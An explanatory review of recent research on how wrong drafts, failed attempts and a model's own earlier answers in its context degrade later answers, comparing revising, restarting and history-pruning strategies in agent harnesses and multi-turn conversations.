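Most of the support is lost because the question contributes less. The word "Computers" doesn't directly reduce support for "Berlin". The intrusion heads also seem to read the irrelevant sentence directly, since removing the copied material from stage two barely changed what they attended to.

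A head's attention always adds up to one, so blocking irrelevant text removes that text's contribution and strengthens the rest. If the text received a share *a* of the head's attention, everything else is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*), or 1.25 for a share of 20%. Blocking irrelevant text in about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the accuracy that four models had lost to distractions, averaged over four sets of questions. Replacing the whole internal state at the last position with one from a run without the distraction recovered 97.6%, so nearly all of the damage passes through that state.

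Neither method is much use to someone building a harness. Both require access to the model's internals, and both need someone to specify which text is irrelevant, in which case the harness could delete that text instead.

The same pathway may explain why irrelevant blocks broke Serval's counter, if some heads attend to the block instead of the previous count. Nobody has tested this. Kukreja and colleagues studied only single prompts, not conversations, and used models with at most about 8 billion parameters. The pathway also explains self-conditioning poorly, because a wrong running total isn't irrelevant text. It is where the model should look to work out its next answer.

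### Whether training makes models continue a bad record

Sinha and colleagues suggest a broader explanation. Models spend much of their training predicting the most likely next piece of text. After a long record of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation, and a better predictor would be more likely to continue the pattern. This would explain why larger models were still affected by earlier errors. It would also connect self-conditioning with the useful ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

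Several findings fit this idea. The Gemma3 models that stopped reasoning once their old reasoning had disappeared were imitating the format of their own history. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that agents attend strongly to their own previous responses and imitate them as if they were examples. The source a claim is attributed to also seems to matter. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen, Su and colleagues took a wrong claim from a model's own thoughts and relabelled it as coming from another source, such as the user. The model explicitly corrected the relabelled claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, even though the wording was identical.

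One answer can also affect the next through the model's internal state. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as yes or no and measured how the second one shifted. Each answer left a trace in the model's internal state, in much the same direction for every topic, and removing that trace eliminated at least 83% of the shift. This is closer to self-conditioning than the intrusion pathway is, because the influence comes from the model's own answer. But the experiment measured the effect of any first answer, mistaken or not, and it ran with thinking off.

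None of these studies shows that next-token training is the cause. Experiments that change the training give suggestive but mixed evidence. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recognize and fix artificial errors in their reasoning. Performance hardly improved, and the models often repeated a mistake right after noticing it. Nam and colleagues had more success adding artificial errors to reinforcement learning, which improved results in bad contexts by 43% to 60% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that rewarding success weakens a model's tendency to continue the pattern in its context, but it doesn't show where the tendency came from. A more direct test would give the same error-filled histories to one model before and after reinforcement learning, with thinking off both times.

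## Whether warnings and checks undo the effect of a failed attempt

Many harnesses send failed work back to the model with a critique and ask for a revision, as Anthropic's application builder did after each sprint. On the harness view, this is how an agent recovers from its mistakes, but on the context view it is risky because the model rereads the failed attempt while writing the next one. If a clear warning cancels the influence of the failed attempt, developers mainly need good checkers. If it doesn't, it may be better to discard the attempt when a check fails and start again. The experiments on self-conditioning in simple steps don't show whether warnings work, because nothing in those histories marked the errors.

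### One wrong draft

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the term *contextual drag* for the way a failed attempt in the context pulls later answers towards similar errors. In *Contextual Drag*, they tested 11 models on 8 sets of problems in competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles, though the commercial models took only the mathematics tests. Each model answered each of its problems 16 times with no draft, 16 times with one wrong draft in its context and 16 times with two. The drafts were wrong answers that strong open models had actually produced. The researchers instructed the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas.

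One wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on the AIME problems, a difference of one answer in 160. It fell further on problems from HMMT 2025, another competition, from 91.1% to 84.8%, or 21 answers out of 336. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on the HMMT problems both with and without a wrong draft. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

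The problem sets are small because Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the strong open models got right at least twice and wrong at least twice. That left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, so one problem that goes from always right to always wrong changes a score by ten points. The selection also makes the losses look larger than they would be on the whole exam. If wrong drafts did no harm on the other 20 problems, GPT-OSS-20B would lose about 11 points overall instead of 34.

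One wrong draft cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 653 Game of 24 puzzles from 78.5% to 43.4%, so small samples can't explain the effect. The longer context is also an unlikely cause, because correct drafts generally raised scores.

A more serious complication is that the prompts with a wrong draft also told the model to check it. When Cheng and colleagues kept the wrong draft but dropped this instruction, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% on the AIME 2024 problems, so about two thirds of its 34-point loss appeared only when the instruction was included. But the instruction made almost no difference to the same model in the Game of 24, and it raised the score of Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, by 10 points on graduate-level science questions.

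### Copied structure in the Game of 24

The Game of 24 gives the player four whole numbers and asks for an expression that uses each of them once and equals 24. Every answer can be written as a tree with numbers at the leaves and operations at the branch points. *Tree edit distance* measures how much two answers differ by counting the fewest edits needed to turn one tree into the other, where an edit adds, deletes or relabels a node.

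Take the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 as a made-up example. A wrong draft proposes (8 − 2) × 4 + 6, which is 30. After reading it, a model answers (6 − 2) × 4 + 8, which is 24:

```
   Wrong draft            New answer

        +                      +
       / \                    / \
      ×   6                  ×   8
     / \                    / \
    −   4                  −   4
   / \                    / \
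  8   2                  6   2
```

The trees have the same shape, and changing two labels turns one into the other, so the distance is 2. A model that never saw the draft might answer 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2), which is also 24. Its tree is 6 edits from the draft's. Both new answers are correct, so the distance measures resemblance to the draft, not quality.

After reading a wrong draft, models wrote answers closer to it than the ones they wrote without seeing it. They still did so when Cheng and colleagues removed the sentence inviting them to reuse sound ideas, so they seem to borrow the draft's structure even without that suggestion. This borrowing likely causes the failures, because accuracy fell on the same puzzles, though the distances between drafts and answers don't show this on their own.

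### Labels, self-checks and cleaned drafts

A model might simply fail to notice that the draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested this by labelling the draft "INCORRECT" throughout the prompt and warning the model not to copy its final answer. Separately, they went back to the unlabelled runs and picked out the answers in which the model had itself given the verdict "Incorrect". They also tried two ways of cleaning the draft before the model used it. These are the accuracies on the ten AIME 2024 problems, in per cent:

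| Condition | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 51.9 | 66.3 | 65.0 | 83.8 |
| Wrong draft | 17.5 | 43.8 | 41.3 | 67.5 |
| Wrong draft, labelled wrong | 17.5 | 25.0 | 48.8 | 76.9 |
| Wrong draft, model found it wrong | 28.5 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 93.3 |
| Draft revised first | 52.5 | 80.0 | 46.3 | 74.4 |
| Draft filtered first | 53.1 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 84.4 |

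The label helped Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-32B a little, made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B, and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. After the warning, answers in the Game of 24 still resembled the draft.

General-knowledge questions were an exception, as five of the six models scored higher with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues note that these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the questions are multiple choice, so the label rules out one option.

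Some models recovered when they detected the error themselves. In runs where they correctly rejected the draft, Nemotron-32B and the smaller Nemotron model beat their no-draft scores on all four mathematics sets, but GPT-OSS-20B remained well below its no-draft score on all four. The comparison favours recovery, because a model probably detects errors more often on problems that are easy for it. This makes GPT-OSS-20B's low scores more striking.

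Cleaning the draft worked better but required extra calls. In one method, revision, one call revises the draft and a second solves the problem with the revised version in its context. In the other, filtering, the model writes a general plan without seeing the draft, keeps only the correct steps of the draft that fit the plan, and then solves the problem with those steps. Filtering brought all four models roughly back to their no-draft scores on AIME 2024, but on a test of predicting the inputs of short programs, Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% with filtering and 75.8% with no draft. The extra calls may also account for some of the benefit, since GPT-OSS-120B did far better with a revised draft than with none.

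Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found an error. They made 40,000 training examples by taking a check that correctly rejected a draft and adding a fresh solution that never mentioned the draft. In another 40,000 examples, the model accepted a correct draft. With a wrong draft, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 17.5% to 40.6% after training, still below 51.9%. On AIME 2025, it rose by only about 2 points. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

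The trained model still has the draft in its context when it starts again. A harness can give it a true fresh start by making a new call that leaves the draft out.

### Revising against sampling again

Cheng and colleagues also let GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, whether they were right or wrong. Its accuracy fell over the iterations, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts rose steadily. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) explains that critique should be compared with repeated sampling because three rounds of critique take seven calls, and seven independent attempts might have done better. With the same number of tokens, two well-known critique methods did worse than repeated sampling in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

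Voting works without a checker. Where a checker exists, the natural rival to revision is to try again until the work passes. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared the two on 378 short programming tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight retries, and only the text added to the original prompt varied. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Model size | Nothing added | Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | Failed program and test output | The same, with a written diagnosis first |
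|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The tests triggered the retries in every column, so knowing that a program had failed was useful throughout. Showing the model what had gone wrong had no measurable benefit over telling it only that the program had failed. When the model could see the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it could not. Verma calls this anchoring. In a separate test, adding solutions to other tasks to the prompt did no measurable harm, which suggests that the problem is the failed attempt rather than extra code in general.

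The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, and at 7 billion parameters it was no longer statistically clear. GPT-5's small losses in mathematics fit the same trend. The tasks were also short, so starting over lost little work.

Advice based on a failed attempt can help a model that starts over without seeing that attempt. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 failures. Within five retries, plain resampling recovered 68.3% of them. Adding short rules chosen to match the failure, such as grasping an object before lifting it, raised this to 85.3% when the model didn't see the failed program. When the model saw the failed program along with the rules and had to edit it, recovery fell to 21.4%. Because the model was both shown the failed code and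 told to edit it, it isn't clear which change caused the drop.

Recovery was 86.1% even with rules chosen for a different kind of failure on the same task. The useful part was apparently general advice about the task, which a developer could have put in the first prompt. But on a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the wrong advice to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

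### When revision wins

Revision sometimes works. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models their own previous solution, described it neutrally as "a previous attempt" and asked them to solve the problem independently. Repeating this raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five mathematics competitions from 60.1% to 66.3%. The method also beat majority voting while generating 68.6% fewer tokens. But in the contextual drag experiment, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 30.6% when it read a wrong draft.

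The two results are compatible, because most of the solutions that Qwen3-8B reread in the first experiment were probably right. Wu and colleagues give the condition. If a revision fixes a wrong answer with probability *f* and breaks a right one with probability *b*, then a model with accuracy *a* improves exactly when

*f*(1 − *a*) > *b* *a*.

If the rates stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards *f*/(*f* + *b*). *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) applies the same accounting to refinement combined with voting, where accuracy rises when recoveries outnumber regressions.

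A checker can change whether revising or restarting works better. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is right 60% of the time, a revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, and a fresh attempt succeeds on 35% of the problems the model has just failed. Without a checker, revising every answer gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 65%, while replacing every first attempt with a fresh one still gives 60%. With a perfect checker, the model keeps its right answers and redoes only the wrong ones. Revising those gives 68%, and restarting them gives 74%.

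So a loop without a checker can reasonably revise, while a loop with a reliable checker should restart whenever a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed than a revision. The contextual drag experiment measured roughly these two chances on the AIME 2024 problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, they were 51.9% for a fresh attempt and 17.5% for a revision. For GPT-5, they were 88.8% and 88.1%, so it would gain almost nothing from restarting on these problems.

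### Later solutions in one chain of reasoning

A reasoning model often finishes one solution and then tries others before it answers, so it can revise its work without a harness. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution with the later ones for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025. Among cases where at least one was wrong, the later solutions turned a right answer wrong in 13.0%, turned a wrong answer right in 7.1%, and left a wrong answer wrong in 79.9%. By these figures, a later solution corrected a wrong first one only about 8% of the time.

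The title stands for "forest of errors". Jiang and colleagues used language models to trace each error to the earlier one that probably led to it, which gave a set of trees. Correcting the error at the root of a tree slowed the spread considerably, but correcting a late error did little because the earlier errors behind it kept leading to new ones.

They also inserted warnings about early errors at different points in Qwen3-8B's reasoning. During the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it did so only about 5% of the time, and in 64.2% of cases it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. A warning may therefore work best before the model has built much on the mistake. But errors that survive into later solutions may also be harder to correct, and the context is longer by then.

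Their remedy, RED, improves the first solution and discards the rest. It raised accuracy by up to 19.0% and cut token use by 37.7% to 70.4%. Since RED also intervenes during the first solution, these gains can't all be attributed to discarding the later ones. They also didn't compare the later solutions with fresh solutions to the same problems, so the study doesn't show that reading the first solution made the later ones worse.

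### Restarting an agent

An agent's failed work remains in its files as well as in its conversation. *SWE-Residual* (2026) reports that five frontier coding agents succeeded much less often when they inherited another agent's flawed work than when they started clean. In the failed runs, agents showed "acceptance bias": they let the inherited work define what was left to do, without checking that work against the original request.

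*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that restarts helped less when they threw away the old files. A small monitoring model watched Qwen3.6-27B repair software and stopped runs that looked likely to fail. The agent then either started again from nothing (a cold restart) or started a new conversation in which it could inspect, apply or discard the old edits. These edits were presented as unverified and were not applied by default. The success rate was 66.6% without restarts, 66.8% with cold restarts and 71.8% with the optional edits.

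By the published rates, the monitor stopped about 194 of 500 runs, about 80 of which would have succeeded. Cold restarts gained little because they rescued about 23 failures but lost about 22 successes. With the optional edits, the agent rescued about 33 failures and lost about 7 successes. More than half of this advantage came from losing fewer of the runs the monitor had stopped by mistake. A test that detects actual failures would cause fewer false alarms than a monitor that predicts failure. The optional edits used 43.8% more tokens than a normal run, while cold restarts used 18.2% more. Wang and colleagues chose edits over a written summary of the stopped run because they had noticed that long summaries drew the new attempt back into the old reasoning.

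A fixed call limit is a poor trigger for restarting an attempt. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) used recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting every attempt after 16 calls, with 30 calls in total. GPT-5.6 Luna's estimated success rate rose by 2.3 points, but the whole gain came from one failed run. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls to finish, lost 42.3 points. In a live test on four hard tasks, the harness cleared the conversation after repeated invalid tool requests but kept the files. None of the 20 attempts with this reset succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it. The test had too few successes to show much about contamination, but it gave no sign that the old conversation was the main obstacle.

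An agent can also resume from an earlier point and keep only the work done before it went wrong. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) returned each of 223 failed Qwen3-coder runs to the last recorded reasoning step before its first edit to the source code. Continuing with no new message fixed 9 of them. Telling the agent that its last reasoning step might be wrong fixed 13, and giving it a repair plan from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 79. Giving the same plans to an agent that started from scratch fixed 81, but took twice as many calls and 22% more tokens.

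The warning alone did little, as in the mathematics tests, but the agent ran at the lowest randomness setting and would tend to repeat itself anyway. Once the agent had a good plan, its old investigation did no visible harm, perhaps because it hadn't yet made any changes based on its mistaken idea. Patel and colleagues found that intervening later worked less well, since the plan then had to reverse changes the agent had already made.

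How much to restore also depends on where the progress is. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved complete snapshots of the machine and let agents branch from them. This beat retrying from scratch mainly when useful work lay outside the code repository, in databases or running services that a list of code edits can't recreate. (Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the study used.)

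## Whether removing a model's earlier answers improves later ones

A harness can discard a program that fails a test, but ordinary conversations rarely include tests. When a user adds a detail to an earlier request, the model's first answer stays in the context whether or not it was good, and it may contain a guess about that detail. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse models do when instructions arrive over several turns. Later studies have tried to find out how much of the loss comes from the model's own answers.

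### One task, split over several messages

Laban and colleagues took 600 complete tasks from existing benchmarks for programming, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captioning and document summarization. They split each task into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn. Each of fifteen models did every task ten times whole and ten times split.

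One of the mathematics problems splits like this:

| Piece | What follows from the pieces so far |
|---|---|
| How long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight? | Nothing yet |
| The fight is with his sister | Nothing yet |
| He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Nothing yet, without a target |
| He wants 60 | 3 hours, if none melt |
| 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

A model that answers "3 hours" after the fourth piece has assumed that snowballs don't melt. When the fifth piece arrives, it could start again: 20 made minus 8 melted leaves 12 an hour, and 60 ÷ 12 = 5. Or it could patch its old answer. In 3 hours 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, which gives 4.2 hours. That is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra time. (The patch is a made-up example of how an early answer can mislead a later one.)

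This experiment produced the average loss of 39% that Breunig gives as an example of clash. The loss is relative to the score models got when given the whole task at once, and it varied by task. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in mathematics and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Rewording wasn't the main cause, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original score. The scoring even favoured the split version. According to the 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a model could answer after every piece and got credit for its best attempt.

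Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's score in its better runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero still left a gap of about 30 points.

Laban and colleagues blame premature answers for models' poor performance in multi-turn conversations. In programming and mathematics, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The pattern held for nearly every model, but the study did not control when models answered, so the gap may partly reflect harder problems that also invite early guesses. Answers also got longer as conversations went on. The final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers given when the model received the whole task at once, which suggests that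 models added to their old work instead of replacing it.

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much here as the others, although reasoning had protected Qwen3 models from their earlier errors in the running sum. Their replies were 33% longer and may therefore have contained more assumptions.

### Reminding the model of everything the user said

If the model simply lost track of what the user had said, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on four of the tasks:

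| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list of pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Split over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Split, with all pieces listed again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and listed every piece, so it contained all the model needed. GPT-4o had failed 40.9% of the split conversations, and this message recovered 17.5 percentage points, or 43% of the failures. A fresh conversation with the same list would have solved at least 78% of the failed tasks. That minimum assumes it also solved every task that the split conversation solved ((90.9 − 59.1) ÷ 40.9). For GPT-4o-mini, the figures are 32% and 69%.

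So something in the old conversation was still doing harm after the user had restated the whole task and rejected the earlier answers. Similarly, in the mathematics experiments, labelling a draft as wrong often failed to cancel its influence. But the old conversation contained both the user's scattered messages and the model's answers, so the test doesn't show which did the harm.

### How newer models do

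All of these scores are dated, since the models are from 2025 or earlier. More recent models still lose performance on split tasks, though the size of the loss depends on the model and the setup. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of task and scored only the final answer, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole tasks but did not have the smallest loss.

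Other results are less encouraging. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on four kinds of task when given each task whole, but 48.5% when the tasks were split across several turns. GPT-4o-mini's score fell by less. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Chat does worse over several turns than its single-turn answers would predict.

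Splitting a question across turns can also have a benefit that partly offsets the harm. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied questions that require a document search. Rewording the questions caused some of the loss in performance, but delivering the pieces over several turns recovered part of that loss because the system searched again at each turn.

### Replacing every earlier answer with "Acknowledged"

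To isolate the effect of the model's own answers, Li and colleagues edited existing conversations. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. The user's messages and the number of turns stayed the same, so only the model's earlier replies in the context changed.

Removing the models' earlier answers raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577. The gain of 0.027 is statistically clear (confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), but it recovered only about a seventh of the 0.186 that the five models had lost on average from splitting.

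The average change was small, but there were large gains and losses across tasks and models. On tasks that require calls to software tools, scores rose by 0.223, and all five models improved. On programming tasks, scores fell by 0.133. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, removing earlier answers turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures.

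An earlier program often contains work that the next version needs, which could explain the losses in programming. The placeholder itself may also have done some harm. A model that reads five one-word replies might be more likely to give another short reply, just as models in other experiments copied the format of their own history. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated placeholder forms a regular pattern.

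Replacing long answers with one word also shortens the context, and that alone might have caused the gain. To check, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many space-separated words as the original reply. They chose 300 conversations for this test before seeing any results, and 264 were usable. The short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068.

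This is decent evidence that the content of the old answers mattered more than their length. It has limits, though. The confidence interval for the difference between the two runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so an effect of length as large as the main result of 0.027 could have gone unnoticed. Equal numbers of words also don't mean equal numbers of tokens, and for Qwen3-14B the token counts differed substantially. (The gains here are larger than 0.027 because the test used a different set of conversations.)

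### Replacing one answer at a time

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment, Turn Surgery, to find which individual replies made later ones worse. They replaced a single earlier reply with "Acknowledged", then replayed the user's later messages and had the model answer them again. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations. In 151 of these (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score.

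That figure makes harmful answers sound more common than the experiment can show, for three reasons:

- *The conversations were failures to begin with.* Li and colleagues picked cases in which the model did well on the whole task and worse on the split one. On tasks scored right or wrong, every conversation started at zero, so its score could only stay the same or rise. Some of these failures were probably bad luck that another run would have avoided.
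- *Each conversation had several chances.* The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and counted it if any of them helped. If a rerun succeeded 15% of the time by luck alone (a made-up rate), six reruns would produce at least one success in 62% of conversations (1 − 0.85⁶).
- *The model rewrote its later replies.* A better ending could come from the rewriting, not from the missing answer. Results varied even with the randomness set to zero. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the most effective replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

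The share of individual replacements that helped is less inflated by repeated chances. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% made it worse.

A control experiment on 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations separated the effect of replacing a reply from the effect of rewriting everything after it. In one version, the model kept the original reply and rewrote everything that followed. In the other, the researchers replaced the reply before the model rewrote the rest. Replacing the reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rewriting alone, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than their unedited counterpart, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. A single old answer can therefore harm later ones, but replacing one helps much less reliably than the 63.7% figure suggests.

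For the same 40 conversations, replacing all the earlier answers raised the score by 0.358 more than rewriting the final reply while leaving the earlier answers unchanged. The difference between 0.358 and 0.085 might mean that a wrong guess usually appears in several replies, so removing one copy leaves the others. The difference is weak evidence about conversations in general, because these 40 were all failures and had no good answers for the edit to spoil.

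All these experiments replay the user's original messages. A real user who read "Acknowledged" instead of a wrong answer would probably have written something different next.

### Five kinds of history in real conversations

Split benchmark tasks are an extreme case, since every message changes the same answer. In real conversations, people also change the subject, ask follow-up questions and refer to something the model wrote. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds. Each model answered every message after the first, given different amounts of the conversation history.

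GPT-5 acted as the judge. It compared each answer with one written from the full history and decided which was better and which stayed closer to the topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74 of those on quality. The table shows for how many of the four models each reduced history did about as well as the full one, or better:

| What the model read besides the new message | Staying on topic | Quality |
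|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 4 | 3 |
| Only the previous message and answer | 4 | 3 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each answer | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a loose standard here, since it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Still, one-sentence summaries often worked better than the full history, and the reduced histories, apart from deleting everything, used roughly an eighth of the context.

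This is partly because many messages don't need the history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later messages as new requests that made sense alone, 30.5% as specific feedback on an earlier answer, and 33.1% as referring back without such feedback. If a user writes that the second reference isn't working, the model needs its earlier list of references to respond. For a new request, the old answers are mostly a possible distraction.

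In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data with UMAP, a method for plotting complicated data in two dimensions, and later asked for code using t-SNE, another method for the same purpose. When the model's UMAP code was still in the context, it copied the Jaccard metric setting from that code, which introduced a bug. The model wrote a correct t-SNE program when the old code was left out.

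Summaries can prevent this because they keep the topic of an answer without its details. In another case, the model wrote a long program for dividing documents into segments, and the user later asked for a separate test function. The model wrote the function when given the summary, but with the full history it adapted its old program instead. Responses were also about 25% shorter with summaries. GPT-5 may be biased toward shorter answers, but its reasons in these examples were more substantial.

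In the main test, the old answers came from the chat logs, so other models had written most of them. When Huang and colleagues let each model read its own answers instead, replacing them with placeholders worked better than keeping them for the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B, but gave lower quality for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. The effect of a model's own answers therefore differs between models, as Li and colleagues also found.

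To estimate how often old answers cause trouble, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses, or 14.3%. For 96 of these, the researchers replaced the old answers with random encyclopedia text or code of the same length, and found no carried-over errors in the new responses. They conclude that the problem comes from the content of old answers, not their length. This is plausible, but the test was almost certain to give that result, because a model can't carry over a mistake from an answer it hasn't read. The test also doesn't show that the new responses were better, and in one of them GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies.

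### Whether the model misread the user

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the loss on split tasks. They argue that the model can do the task but misunderstands what the user wants. People leave things out, and a model fills the gaps with what an average user would probably mean. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the last answer, the model may take this as approval. In their notation, the chance of a response *R* given the conversation *C* is

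P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*),

where the sum runs over everything the user might intend, *I*. A better model improves the first factor, which is its ability to carry out a clear request. Liu and colleagues claim that larger models and better training alone can't fix the second factor, because the conversation doesn't contain the missing information.

Their remedy is a second model, the *mediator*, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The answering model then works from that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derives from a few pairs of failed conversations and successful single messages. These are the average scores on four kinds of task:

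| Model | Split | Split, with mediator | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 |

(The published average for GPT-5.2 on whole tasks is 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator clearly works, but this doesn't show that misread intent was the cause, because the mediator also hides the earlier answers from the answering model. One of its learned rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. Context contamination could therefore also explain its success. Liu and colleagues could separate the two explanations by giving the answering model both the rewritten request and the old conversation.

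Laban and colleagues' final reminder comes close to that experiment. It gave the model a complete list of requirements but left the old answers in place, and the model still did much worse than with the same list in a fresh conversation. Unclear intent can't easily explain this. In a fresh conversation, models do almost as well with the list as with the original task, so the information isn't missing by the end of a split conversation. Liu and colleagues support their claim about scale with a "relative performance degradation" of about 60% that hardly varies between models, but in Laban and colleagues' results, models kept roughly 60% of their performance.

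However, old answers can't account for the whole loss, because replacing them with "Acknowledged" recovered only about a seventh of it. Models apparently also have trouble combining requirements scattered over several messages. "Acknowledged" could itself mislead a model by suggesting that it has already dealt with each request. The best remedies so far remove the old answers and restate the task, which addresses both the contamination and the scattered requirements.

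### Training a model to wait

The claim that training alone can't solve the problem looks doubtful after Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed 75% to 100% of the gap in mathematics for five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method has two stages:

1. The model learns from examples in which the assistant waits, or asks for a specific missing detail, until the user has supplied everything.
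2. One copy of the model reads the complete list of pieces in a single message, and another reads the split conversation, including its own earlier replies. Training then adjusts the second copy so that its probabilities for each token of the final answer match those of the first.

The model is thus its own teacher, and the teacher has no information that the student lacks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on split problems, about equal to its original 71.5% on the list. Phi-4, the largest of the five, rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% on the list. Only the smallest model got noticeably worse at single messages.

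For Llama 3.1 8B, learning to wait accounted for 10.9 of the 27 points gained. The rest came from the second stage, and most of that depended on practising with replies the model had written itself rather than a fixed set. Training also changes the context indirectly, because a model that asks a short question instead of guessing leaves no wrong answer there to affect later turns. This reduces the need for a harness that removes wrong answers.

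The method transferred to database queries and software tools after a little extra training. That training also taught the models the required answer format, so some of the gains came from learning the format rather than from handling conversation better. After training, Phi-4 scored 89.0% on tool tasks split across several messages, compared with its original 67.3% when it received the same pieces in a single message.

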